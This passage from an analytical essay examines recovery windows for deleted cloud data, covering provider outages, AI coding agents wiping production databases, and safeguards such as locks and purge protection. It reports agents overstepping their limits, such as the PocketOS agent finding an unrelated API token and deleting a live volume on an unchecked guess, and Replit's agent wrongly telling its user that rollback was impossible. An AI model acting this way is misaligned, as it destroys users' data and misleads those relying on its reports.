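Later in 2022, Atlassian reported that it had reviewed its major delete operations, designed delayed and soft deletion for sites and products, and started to build them. It had also reduced the number of internal services that could delete a site. But its promise had become vaguer. Atlassian now said that it would "strengthen" its controls and "enhance" its safeguards, whereas in the review it had said that it would prevent deletions without a soft delete.

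Towards the end of the year, Atlassian announced Site Delayed Deletion, a feature that would suspend a site and its products for 14 days before deleting them. During that time, users would be unable to open the site, and its administrators would see a notice and could ask for the site back. If the script's commands had gone through such a delay in April, Atlassian could have lifted 883 suspensions instead of rebuilding 883 sites. It already suspended and unsuspended sites routinely, for instance when a licence changed.

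The feature was still "upcoming" when Atlassian described it, and it covered less than the original promise, which included every relevant data store as well as whole sites. The recovery exercises were also behind schedule. Atlassian had planned to simulate a deletion on the scale of April's in the last quarter of 2022, but by then it had held only a discussion exercise, with a hands-on test on artificial sites planned for the next quarter. It had, however, added a contact form that customers in trouble could use without logging in.

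### A typo at Azure DevOps

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft's own engineers lost a server in a similar way. They ran Azure DevOps, a service where software teams store code and plan their work, on Azure SQL databases, and an automatic job deleted old database snapshots. According to Microsoft's report, as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, the engineers were making a long series of routine edits to replace outdated code packages across the service. One edit changed the job's command from deleting a database to deleting the server that held it.

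The job deleted a server in southern Brazil that held 17 live databases, and customers there couldn't use the service for over ten hours. Techzine gives two reasons for the delay. Azure's customers can't restore a deleted SQL server themselves, so the DevOps engineers had to ask their colleagues at Azure to do it. The databases also had different backup settings, and making them consistent with one another again took more time.

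Microsoft's DevOps team was in the same position as any other Azure customer. Azure SQL's recovery window could restore the databases only to their original server, and the job had deleted that server. Atlassian's script made a similar mistake, deleting whole customer sites instead of one app within them.

### Where the window should be attached

UniSuper's case shows most clearly why a recovery window can fail to cover a provider's mistake. Google's delay and warning applied only when the customer requested a deletion. The private cloud could be deleted at the end of its term without a request, so neither safeguard applied. Atlassian's review describes no recovery window for sites. When customers deleted something by accident, staff restored it from a backup, a process that worked for one site at a time but not for 883.

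The alternative is to attach the window to the deletion itself. Whether a customer's click, an expired term, a clean-up job or an engineer's script triggered the deletion, the system would first hide the data and start the window. A separate process would destroy the data only after the window ended. Atlassian's original promise describes this design. The system should also warn the data's owner no matter who started the deletion, which might have prevented UniSuper's outage entirely.

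If the window also covers internal deletions, the provider has to store data that it usually does want to remove, and a clean-up job may handle enormous amounts of it. Providers also sometimes have a legal duty to erase data promptly, so they need a way to bypass the window, which an engineer can then use by mistake. Reducing the number of services allowed to delete data, as Atlassian did, limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

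The joint statement on the UniSuper deletion called it "one-of-a-kind", and Google later said that nothing of this nature had happened at Google Cloud before and that the problem wasn't systemic. This is plausible if it refers only to the exact combination of a retired tool, a blank field and a hidden one-year term. That combination probably won't recur, especially since Google checked every other private cloud for it. Outsiders can't verify that nothing similar had happened before, but no earlier case has emerged in the reporting on UniSuper.

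Atlassian's case makes the broader claim hard to accept. Two years before the UniSuper deletion, Atlassian staff had also given an internal tool the wrong input. The tool accepted it, the company's systems handled the deletion as routine, and customers got no warning before their services stopped. Google's search of its database could find other private clouds with the same hidden term, but not another tool with a different dangerous default. The seven-day soft delete addresses that problem better, and Google would hardly have needed to add it if the UniSuper deletion had been a freak event.

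In May 2026, an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account. As in the UniSuper case, this shut down a paying customer's systems without warning, but Google did not delete Railway's data. The Pragmatic Engineer republished its UniSuper article at the time and wrote that Google had "done it again", which overstates the similarity.

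## Why could software and AI agents delete at once what a person could undo?

Until late April 2026, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours after a customer deleted it through the web dashboard, but deleted it immediately if a program sent the same command through the API. The recovery window therefore didn't protect customers from their own scripts or from AI coding agents, which mostly work by sending commands.

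### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a long password that lets a program act for a customer, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletion. The agent sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the volume. Crane says the whole incident took nine seconds.

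The volume held the live database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Like the explanation Replit's agent gave, this is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, but nobody disputes which command it ran, and Railway later published the same command.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date the AI Incident Database uses, but some reports have the wrong date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Crane's post refers to 23 April as the day before the incident and places the deletion on a Friday afternoon. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the post itself to 25 April.

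On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined in those three months were still paying PocketOS, but their accounts were no longer in its database.

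### Why the API skipped the 48 hours

Before the incident, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had explained the recovery window in Railway's dashboard. A customer who deletes a volume first creates a "staged change", which they can review before it takes effect. Railway checks that the customer is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if they have set one up. It then sets a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. Railway destroys the volume at that time unless someone cancels, which clears the deletion time.

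The published code also deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay, or lacks either a user or the identifier of a staged change. A command sent straight to the API has no staged change, which probably explains why the agent's request took effect at once. This is a bad default, because missing information led to the one outcome nobody could reverse. Delaying deletion unless the caller explicitly requested otherwise would have protected PocketOS.

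Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgres volume lost* that two volumes attached at the same place had stopped the database from starting. The customer had then deleted the wrong one with `volumeDelete`. A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to dashboard deletions and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The customer had asked for any snapshot, but the reply didn't mention the offsite copies that Railway would use less than two weeks later. By the customer's account, a person had made this mistake, so the API's lack of a recovery window was dangerous even without an AI agent.

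Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", which suggests an old command that Railway had forgotten to remove. But in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still listed the endpoint as the way to delete a volume and warned that the deletion was permanent. The employee had quoted that warning to antjanlaban.

Immediate deletion was not unusual. DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* warns that deleting a volume can't be undone. According to *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), AWS introduced a recovery window for deleted volumes only in November 2025, and customers have to set a retention period to use it. Railway's inconsistency was arguably more dangerous than having no recovery window, because a customer who had once undone a deletion in the dashboard could reasonably assume that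 every deletion could be undone.

### The founder's account and the company's

Railway published its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a few days after the deletion. The two accounts match on the command but differ on most of the circumstances around it.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | It had full power over everything, and nothing warned PocketOS of this | It had account-wide access; narrower tokens existed, but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious |
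| The volume's own backups | Railway stored them in the volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them "look unavailable" |
| Other copies | PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old | Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer |
| The wait | More than 30 hours without a yes or no | Staff restored the data 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane connected |

Each side is partly right about the token. Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit a token to one environment, but Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or a single environment. A token for staging alone would probably have stopped the agent from reaching the live volume. But none of the token types Abdelwahab describes is limited to one kind of operation. Crane needed a token that only allowed changes to domains, and Railway apparently didn't offer one.

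The disagreement about the backups comes from how Railway's system keeps track of them. When the agent deleted the volume, the system also applied the deletion to everything linked to it, which is called a "cascading" delete, so the backups vanished from PocketOS's dashboard. It isn't clear whether the backups themselves survived. Railway's ordinary backups are snapshots that share unchanged data with the volume instead of copying it, and the last step of a normal deletion is a recursive destroy command on the disk, which usually removes such snapshots too. Railway hasn't said whether the agent's request got that far. Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

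The data was most likely saved by the disaster backups that Railway makes in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. PocketOS couldn't see these backups or restore from them. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab says outright that the restored data came from them, and neither has given the age of the copy. The age matters because if Railway had last copied the volume on Thursday night, Friday's bookings would be missing. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) adds "apparently".

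The 30 hours without an answer and the 30-minute restoration can both be true. Crane contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and by Crane's account Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". (Later in the same post, Crane complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly, so the post isn't entirely consistent.) The data came back on Sunday 26 April, and Crane then praised Cooper for restoring it within half an hour of finding out. If the technical work took only half an hour, PocketOS spent most of those two days waiting for its case to reach someone who knew a copy existed and could use it. If the API had had a 48-hour recovery window, Crane could have restored the volume himself on Friday afternoon.

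### What Railway changed

Railway announced in its *Changelog #0288* that volumes deleted through the API now get the same 48-hour grace period as those deleted in the dashboard. It also delays deleting a volume's backups, so they no longer disappear from view before the volume does. Railway confirmed the grace period in reply to a customer in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*.

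Cooper also promoted a feature called Guardrails, which he described as "very topical", but neither of the two policies it had at the time would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The policies let administrators stop other members from creating public web addresses and public network connections.

In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". This is consistent with the new policy, whose 48-hour window applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping one, as muckenhammer-create learned in May, after the change.

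After the 48 hours, only copies that the customer has exported will survive, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. The October 2026 version of this guide explains how to export the database every night, but its worked example puts the storage bucket in the same project as the database, where an agent with an account-wide token could presumably delete both. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is the better choice. It doesn't mention disaster backups, so customers shouldn't count on them.

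### The course platform that Terraform destroyed

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another Claude agent deleted a database and its visible snapshots from AWS. The database belonged to DataTalks.Club, which runs free data engineering courses, and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the platform, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), writing as alexeyondata.

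On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. He wanted to add it to the course platform's existing set-up, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev was using Terraform, which records what it has built in a "state file". He had just changed computers, and the state file was on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the build and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

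While Claude was doing that, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across. Claude unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. That would have been correct with the new file, but the old one listed the live course platform, so at about 11 p.m. the command removed the platform's database, network and servers.

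Grigorev looked for the automatic snapshot from 2 a.m. AWS's event log showed that it had succeeded, but the snapshot was not in his list. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and within about an hour AWS told him it still held a snapshot he couldn't see. An engineer escalated the case after a long phone call, and AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows.

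So a residual copy saved the data, as one probably did at PocketOS. The command had told AWS to delete everything, and AWS could rightfully have done so. Grigorev writes that everything came back, but if AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, the students' work from the following 21 hours should be missing. He doesn't discuss this.

Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands and for never having tested a restore. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the database. Claude can still propose changes to his systems, but he runs the commands himself.

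### Later deletions by agents

The cases that followed mostly fell outside any provider's recovery window. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a live database at Supabase, a hosting company. Drawing on the developer's Reddit post, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the agent gave the live database's address to a tool meant for a scratch database. The tool emptied the database and rebuilt it from an outdated plan, affecting all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the plan didn't include them. The database still existed, so a recovery window for deleted databases wouldn't have applied. Most of the contents were restored from backups and other sources.

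In another case from Reddit, reported in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (2026), a Claude agent was clearing out a test folder on a developer's own computer that contained 614 links to live files. The agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have rebuilt them. The developer had no other copy, and there was no provider to ask for a recovery.

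William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes and came back from lunch to a message saying it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026), the files were restored through Dropbox, the file storage service, as Claude's message had suggested.

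Other cases are harder to judge. In spring 2026, johanstivenrengifo complained in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's own agent, asked to analyse a connection error, had instead deleted the database and its disk. Nobody replied publicly. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent submits every destructive change for review before making it, so either the customer approved the deletion or this safeguard failed.

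The evidence is also poor for the Swedish season of *The Challenge*, a television competition that lost its finished edit in October. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (2026) relays a newspaper's anonymous sources, who blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup system. A working backup would have saved the edit in either case. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* (2026) reports that the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but it will not air until 2027.

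### Research on undo for agents

Few researchers have built agents that can reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods and keep a memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, about 6%. That figure combines three abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey describes the last ability, which PocketOS needed, as even rarer.

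Much of the recent work uses checkpoints. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the agent's working text together with the state of its environment. If an attempt goes wrong, it restores both to an earlier point but keeps notes on what failed, so the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool to call when it is repeating steps without making progress or relying on an assumption that now looks false. The tool accepts only a reason and can't change the environment directly.

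Neither method would have helped PocketOS much. A checkpoint covers only the environment that the agent's software controls, which did not include Railway's disks. A rollback tool works only if the agent recognises its mistake, and there is no sign that the PocketOS agent realised it had acted on a false assumption until Crane asked.

Another approach is to prepare, for each action, a second action that reverses it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM writes the reversing actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done, and a separate "undo agent" works back through the list if a severity score calls for it. *POLAR* argues that people can check such a rollback only after it has run. Its own method compares the planned commands with the current state of the system before they run, though it doesn't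 simulate the full result.

These systems can undo an action only if there is another action that reverses it. Until late April 2026, `volumeDelete` had none, so even a perfect undo agent could not have called one. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agents' actions by how reversible they are, and Railway shows why this is difficult. The same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but permanent through the API, so a classifier would have had to take into account which of the two was used.

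Railway's recovery window now makes it possible to undo a deletion, but an agent usually can't do this itself. According to a Railway support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, volumes are restored through a link emailed to the workspace's administrators. Involving a person is probably wise when an agent has just deleted something by mistake, but the volume can't be restored until someone reads the email.

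### Is a delay enough?

The best argument for a delay is that, unlike a confirmation question, it doesn't require good judgement from whoever sends the command. Crane asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent could probably type the name itself, and an owner who gets a message can still approve the wrong deletion. Limited tokens depend on someone having chosen the right one months earlier. A delay still works after the agent, the token and the instructions have all failed, provided that someone notices in time; Crane noticed within ten minutes.

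But an agent may not report what it has done. Abdelwahab claims that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse. He gives no figures, and the agents in the Supabase, Reddit and Baude cases all stopped and reported the damage without being asked. Those cases may not be typical, though, because an unreported deletion is less likely to reach the news. Grigorev found out because his website went down. If the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opens, 48 hours would probably have passed before anyone looked for it. An agent's report can also be wrong, as when Replit's agent told its user that rollback was impossible.

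The email to administrators helps because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or competence, but it still has to arrive. In *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* (2026), a customer reported that no email had come as the 48-hour window was running out. Railway's bot answered that the volume was still attached and nearly full, so there may have been no deletion to announce.

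An agent may also repeat a deletion that has already worked, as a person did about five times in August 2026. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon reported that `volumeDelete` had returned `true` but the volume still appeared in the list. The customer tried the command line, then the API, then attached the volume to new services and deleted those. Railway explained that the first attempt had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. The customer said a message such as "queued for deletion" would have cleared up the confusion immediately.

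No harm came of this, since the customer wanted the volume gone and the repeated commands apparently didn't shorten the window. An agent in the same position could do more damage. If it sees the volume still listed and concludes that the deletion failed, it may try a stronger method, such as wiping the volume, which would destroy the data that the window was protecting. A clear API response that included the date of permanent deletion would be an easy improvement.

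Restoring deleted data gets harder once people or agents have continued working without it. By the time PocketOS got its Friday database back, its customers had spent a weekend working with a three-month-old copy and adding bookings by hand. Someone then had to merge the weekend's changes with the restored database, and neither company has described how. An agent that responds to a missing database by creating an empty one and continuing to work would cause the same problem much faster.

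A repair can also leave a scheduled deletion in place. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service in August 2026, then recreated it and reattached the old volume. The website was back online, but Railway was still set to delete the volume permanently on 12 August. egartei5 knew this and asked for help. An agent that checked only whether the website worked would have reported the problem solved, and the data would have been deleted days later.

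The main objection to delaying every deletion is that scripts rely on immediate deletion. Railway's API had always carried out a command as soon as it accepted the token, and Abdelwahab describes this as the contract that customers' automated systems depended on. Software teams often create a database, run tests on it and delete it many times a day. If each deleted database is kept for 48 hours, it can take up space or count towards a limit. A customer on Railway's free plan reported in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that a deleted volume still counted towards the allowance and blocked a new deployment, and asked for a way to force the deletion.

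This is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify making immediate deletion the default. Providers can leave soft-deleted volumes out of a customer's limits, and the author of a test script that needs the space can add one line to request a purge. PocketOS couldn't have added a line to protect its database that Friday afternoon, because it didn't know the agent was about to delete it.

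## Who can skip a recovery window or end it early, and what stops them?

If a test script can request a purge, so can any other program or person with the same permission. A recovery window therefore protects data only from those who can't purge it. It works well when an employee deletes the wrong database, but it may do nothing against an angry administrator, an intruder using an administrator's account or a tool that purges automatically.

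### Settings that skip the window

AWS Secrets Manager normally gives customers at least a week to restore a deleted secret, such as a password, but they can skip this window by adding `--force-delete-without-recovery` to the delete command. According to AWS, the same permission, `secretsmanager:DeleteSecret`, covers both kinds of deletion. Anyone who can delete a secret with a recovery window can therefore also delete it immediately, unless an administrator writes a narrower rule.

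Customers can skip the protection on databases too. Someone deleting an Amazon RDS database can decline the final snapshot, and a Snowflake customer can set the recovery window to zero. The zero setting is probably more dangerous, because someone chooses it long before the deletion, and whoever later drops a table may not know the window is missing.

Terraform, the tool that destroyed DataTalks.Club's database, purges some resources by default. When it removes an Azure key vault, it also purges the vault unless someone has changed the setting, according to a guide from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, for programmers who extend the tool. So someone who removes a key vault with Terraform may lose it within minutes, though they could normally recover it if they had deleted it on Azure's web page. OpenFabr's *The Features Block* lists similar settings for other Azure products, including one that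 stores logs, but its sample values may not be the defaults.

### Why customers skip it

Many customers skip the window because a soft-deleted resource keeps its name reserved. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains that key vault names are unique worldwide, so nobody can create a new vault with the name of a soft-deleted one. Likewise, a new key or secret can't reuse the name of a soft-deleted one in the same vault. A team that deletes its test systems every evening and rebuilds them with the same names every morning would have a name conflict at the first rebuild.

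AWS customers get an error if they try to create a secret with the same name as one awaiting deletion. AWS tells them to delete the old secret permanently, using the option that skips the recovery window. When it introduced that option, AWS (2018) said it would help customers whose automated jobs delete and recreate secrets.

This advice is reasonable for a test password that a script creates every night, but risky for someone who gets the error while repairing a mistaken deletion, because they may need the old secret. Restoring it would also resolve the name conflict, and they could then change its value. Terraform appears to have a setting that recovers a deleted Azure key vault instead of trying to create another.

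Cost is sometimes also a reason to skip a recovery window or end it early, although AWS charges nothing for secrets awaiting deletion. Google Cloud keeps charging for the Oracle databases it hosts while the project that contains them is in its recovery period. Its *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* says that customers can stop the charges by deleting the databases before shutting down the project, but then can't recover them.

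### Deletion protection and project liens

Deletion protection makes a delete command fail until someone turns it off. AWS and Google offer it on their managed databases. Azure customers can put resource locks on a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. A lock overrides the permissions of every user, according to Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025), an account of an attack on a large company.

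Deletion protection works well against accidents. A script aimed at the wrong database gets an error, and someone has to decide separately to remove the lock before the deletion can go ahead. But an administrator with permission to remove the lock can do so and repeat the command. An AI agent with that permission could do the same, especially if it treats the error as an obstacle to finishing its task. Deletion protection also doesn't stop deletion inside a database, so the shop's employee could still drop the orders table.

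Google Cloud's equivalent for projects is a lien, which blocks deletion of the project until someone removes it. The person who places the lien can record a reason for colleagues who find it later. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* lists project deletion as the only action a lien can block. Someone can still delete every database and storage bucket inside the project.

If a lien had been in place, Arine would have had to remove it before shutting down a project whose storage bucket was still in use. Google places some liens automatically, for example on projects with Oracle databases and on projects whose service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people) can be attached to resources in other projects. Deleting either kind of project could break something that its owner has forgotten about.

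### Separate permissions and a second person's approval

To skip the recovery window in Azure Key Vault, a user must delete a secret and then purge it, which requires a separate permission. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* says nobody has this permission by default, not even the subscription owner. This is better than AWS's single permission for secrets, because a company can let its engineers delete secrets without letting them skip the recovery window.

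The separation works only if companies grant the purge permission sparingly. A company might give it to Terraform's account so that nightly rebuilds work, and any agent using that account would then have it too. A subscription owner doesn't have the permission by default but can usually grant it to themselves, so the separation only slows down a full administrator.

Some companies want a second person to agree before anyone removes a safeguard. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* explains how to arrange this for liens on projects that contain backups:

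1. The company takes the Owner role away from its engineers, because that role includes permission to remove liens.
2. It creates a role that can change liens and do nothing else.
3. An engineer who needs to remove a lien requests that role and gives a reason.
4. Someone else, perhaps on the security team, approves the request.
5. Google grants the role for a limited time, such as an hour, and then withdraws it automatically.

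The arrangement fails if the company forgets the first step, since any remaining Owner can remove the lien alone. One of the few administrators who control everyone's roles could presumably also get around it by granting the permission directly. And two people can still make the same mistake, because an approver who sees a request to remove the lien from an "unused" project may know no more than the engineer about what depends on it.

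### Purge protection

Purge protection is a setting on an Azure key vault that prevents anyone from purging the vault or its contents before the recovery window ends. Microsoft says that neither administrators nor Microsoft itself can override it or turn it off, and no permission exists to bypass it.

Microsoft strongly recommends purge protection for live systems but leaves it off by default. Unless the customer turns it on, an administrator can end the recovery window at any time.

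Purge protection guarantees that the customer can recover the keys in a deleted vault, but it doesn't prevent the deletion, so programs that need those keys will still fail. Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'* warns that deleting a vault also deletes its role assignments, which determine who may use it. Customers have to recreate these after restoring the vault, so they should keep a list of them elsewhere.

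### Retention locks on backups

A retention lock prevents backups from being deleted early, much as purge protection does for keys. AWS Backup, a service that stores backups of many AWS products, keeps them in containers called vaults. When a customer locks a vault, AWS refuses any request to delete a backup before its expiry date, even from the root user. The customer can choose between two types of lock.

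| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the lock | Anyone with the right permission, at any time | Anyone with the right permission during the grace time; afterwards nobody, including AWS |
| Grace time | None needed | At least 72 hours, chosen by the customer |
| Good protection against | Accidents and ordinary users | Full administrators and intruders too |

In governance mode, the lock is another form of deletion protection, because a full administrator has the permission that AWS lists for removing it. Only compliance mode is a retention lock in the strict sense, since AWS says that neither users nor its own support staff can remove the lock. But a new compliance lock offers little protection against an administrator for its first three days, because AWS allows changes until the grace time ends.

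A lock preserves the backups already in the vault whether or not they contain anything useful, so it would have preserved mycal2's copies of an empty database. An administrator can probably also stop new backups, in which case the newest locked copy would become increasingly out of date.

### Copies in an account that the administrators can't reach

A company can also keep backups in a separate account with different administrators and passwords, so that a person with full rights over the live account has none over the backups. This also helps with accidents, because `terraform destroy` run in the live account can't delete a copy in an account that Terraform can't log in to.

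A separate account helps only if an attacker who gets into the main account can't also get into the separate one. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report by Google's security firm Mandiant on the break-ins it investigates, describes a company that lost its backups because attackers could reach the credentials for its cloud accounts. They deleted millions of backup objects from cloud storage and dozens of local backups. A separate account adds little protection if its password is stored in the main account. An administrator of an AWS organisation's management account may also have power over both accounts if they belong to that organisation.

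Backups can survive an attack and still be hard to use. In another of Mandiant's cases, attackers deleted the backup system's settings but couldn't destroy the data, which was on storage that nobody could alter. The company couldn't reach the data through its backup software and needed lengthy help from the software's maker before it could start restoring. Mandiant therefore recommends practising a full restore from isolated backups, according to TechInformed's *Google refreshes destructive attack guidance for cloud control planes*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to keep backups offline and test them regularly.

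### An administrator tries to delete everything

Suppose the shop keeps its orders in an Amazon RDS database that has deletion protection on and is encrypted with a KMS key. Every night, AWS Backup puts a copy in a vault, where it stays for 35 days. The shop has locked the vault in compliance mode, and the lock's grace time has ended. The shop also copies the backups to a second AWS account with its own key and administrators.

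In the early hours of 1 June, someone with full administrator rights over the first account tries to delete the database, its backups and its key.

| The administrator tries to | What is in the way | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | Deletion protection | No, because the administrator can turn it off |
| Leave no final snapshot or automatic backups | Nothing | No |
| Delete snapshots that the shop made by hand | Nothing | No |
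| Delete the backups in the locked vault | The compliance lock | Yes, until each backup expires |
| Destroy the key | A waiting period of at least seven days | Only until 8 June |
| Delete the copies in the second account | The administrator has no rights there | Yes |

The newest locked backup stays in the vault until early July, but AWS could destroy its encryption key on 8 June. If the shop checks its keys on 3 June, it can cancel the deletion, enable the key again and restore the orders from the last nightly backup. If it doesn't check until 10 June, the locked backups will be intact but unreadable, and the shop will have to use the copies in the second account, which need a different key.

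The shop will notice the missing database long before 8 June, because its website will be down. But people busy rebuilding a website might not think to look at the encryption keys. Anyone who finds that an administrator account has deleted a database should check that same day for keys awaiting deletion.

If the shop had chosen governance mode, the administrator could have removed the lock and deleted those backups the same night. Without the second account, recovery would have depended on someone cancelling the key's deletion within a week.

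On Azure with purge protection on, the shop could have recovered its key for 90 days under the default retention period, well after the backups expired. Without that protection, an administrator with the purge permission could have destroyed the key that night.

The administrator could also try to close the whole AWS account. AWS would probably delete even a locked vault eventually, but the shop could reopen the account during its recovery window if it regained control of the root user.

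### An attack on a company's Azure backups

In August 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 broke into a large, unnamed company with several subsidiaries. The attackers gained full control of one of the company's Azure environments, copied its data and then began deleting the originals and the backups, so that the company could recover only by paying them.

Some of the attackers' deletions failed because the company had used resource locks and immutability policies (Azure's retention locks for stored files). The attackers then removed several of the resource locks and some of the immutability policies, and deleted much of what these had protected. Files covered by the remaining immutability policies survived.

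Microsoft doesn't explain why some of the immutability policies failed, but the customer probably hadn't locked them. Azure lets customers try out a policy before locking it, and an administrator can delete the policy until it is locked.

The attackers also tried to make the remaining files unreadable by encrypting them and deleting the key. Soft delete lets a customer retrieve a deleted key, but Microsoft overstates the protection when it says this prevents such an attack from working. An attacker with full control might be able to purge the key as well, which is presumably why Microsoft recommends purge protection later in the same write-up. Microsoft doesn't say whether the attacked company recovered the key, how much data it lost or whether it paid.

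None of these safeguards could undo the theft. The attackers had copied the data before deleting it, and they still demanded a ransom.

Storm-0501 went after backups, and Mandiant found that ransomware groups in 2025 had more generally shifted towards destroying their victims' ability to recover. Mandiant mainly sees companies that needed outside help, so its cases are probably worse than average. Even so, a company that plans only for accidental deletion leaves out a threat that investigators now see regularly.

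### When a lock protects a mistake

The main objection to strong locks is that they also prevent people from correcting mistakes. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a post on AWS's support forum, a customer describes accidentally setting a backup's retention to "forever" and storing it in a vault locked in compliance mode. The vault's six-day setting didn't override the mistake. The customer asked how to get rid of the backup, and someone replied that nobody, including AWS, could change its retention. The customer may have to pay for storage for as long as they keep the account.

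Locks can also hinder ordinary maintenance. AWS's *How do I migrate an Amazon RDS continuous backup recovery point* covers moving a database's point-in-time backups out of a locked vault. If customers just send new backups to another vault, the old ones keep expiring on schedule and the new job reports a problem. With Azure's purge protection, a team that needs to reuse a deleted vault's name has to recover the old vault or wait for the window to end.

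A lien can remain after the software that placed it is retired. In *Cannot delete project due to Dialogflow V1 agent lien*, a Google Cloud customer couldn't delete a project because an old version of Dialogflow, Google's chatbot service, had placed a lien on it. Google had since retired that version, and the customer could no longer open the page for managing it. The advice on the forum was to ask Google's support staff to remove the lien. This is annoying, but it is at least possible, unlike removing a compliance lock.

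The objection to locked backups is strongest where a company stores personal data that the law may require it to erase. An administrator who receives a valid erasure request can delete a customer's records from the live database but not from a locked backup. A lock lasting several years could prevent an unlikely loss but create a serious legal problem.

I think this is a reason to make locks shorter and set them more carefully, rather than do without them. A company can try its settings in governance mode first, then use the grace time in compliance mode to check what it is about to make permanent. The 72-hour minimum is rather short for this if the lock starts on a Friday. AWS's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes another precaution, an organisation-wide rule that limits the retention periods administrators can choose when they lock a vault.

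Companies also don't need to lock everything. A team can leave purge protection off a test database that a script rebuilds every night, so that it can purge the database whenever it needs to reuse the name. The customer orders are worth locking, because the extra storage for a few weeks of locked backups will probably cost far less than losing the orders.

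## How long should a recovery window be?

Locks and separate permissions stop people from ending a recovery window early. If nobody does, the window can bring data back when it covers the deletion and someone notices and acts before it closes. As a formula:

P(rescue) = c × P(D + R < W)

- P(rescue) is the chance that the window brings back something deleted by mistake.
- c is the share of mistaken deletions that the window covers.
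- D is the detection time, from the deletion until someone who can act on it notices.
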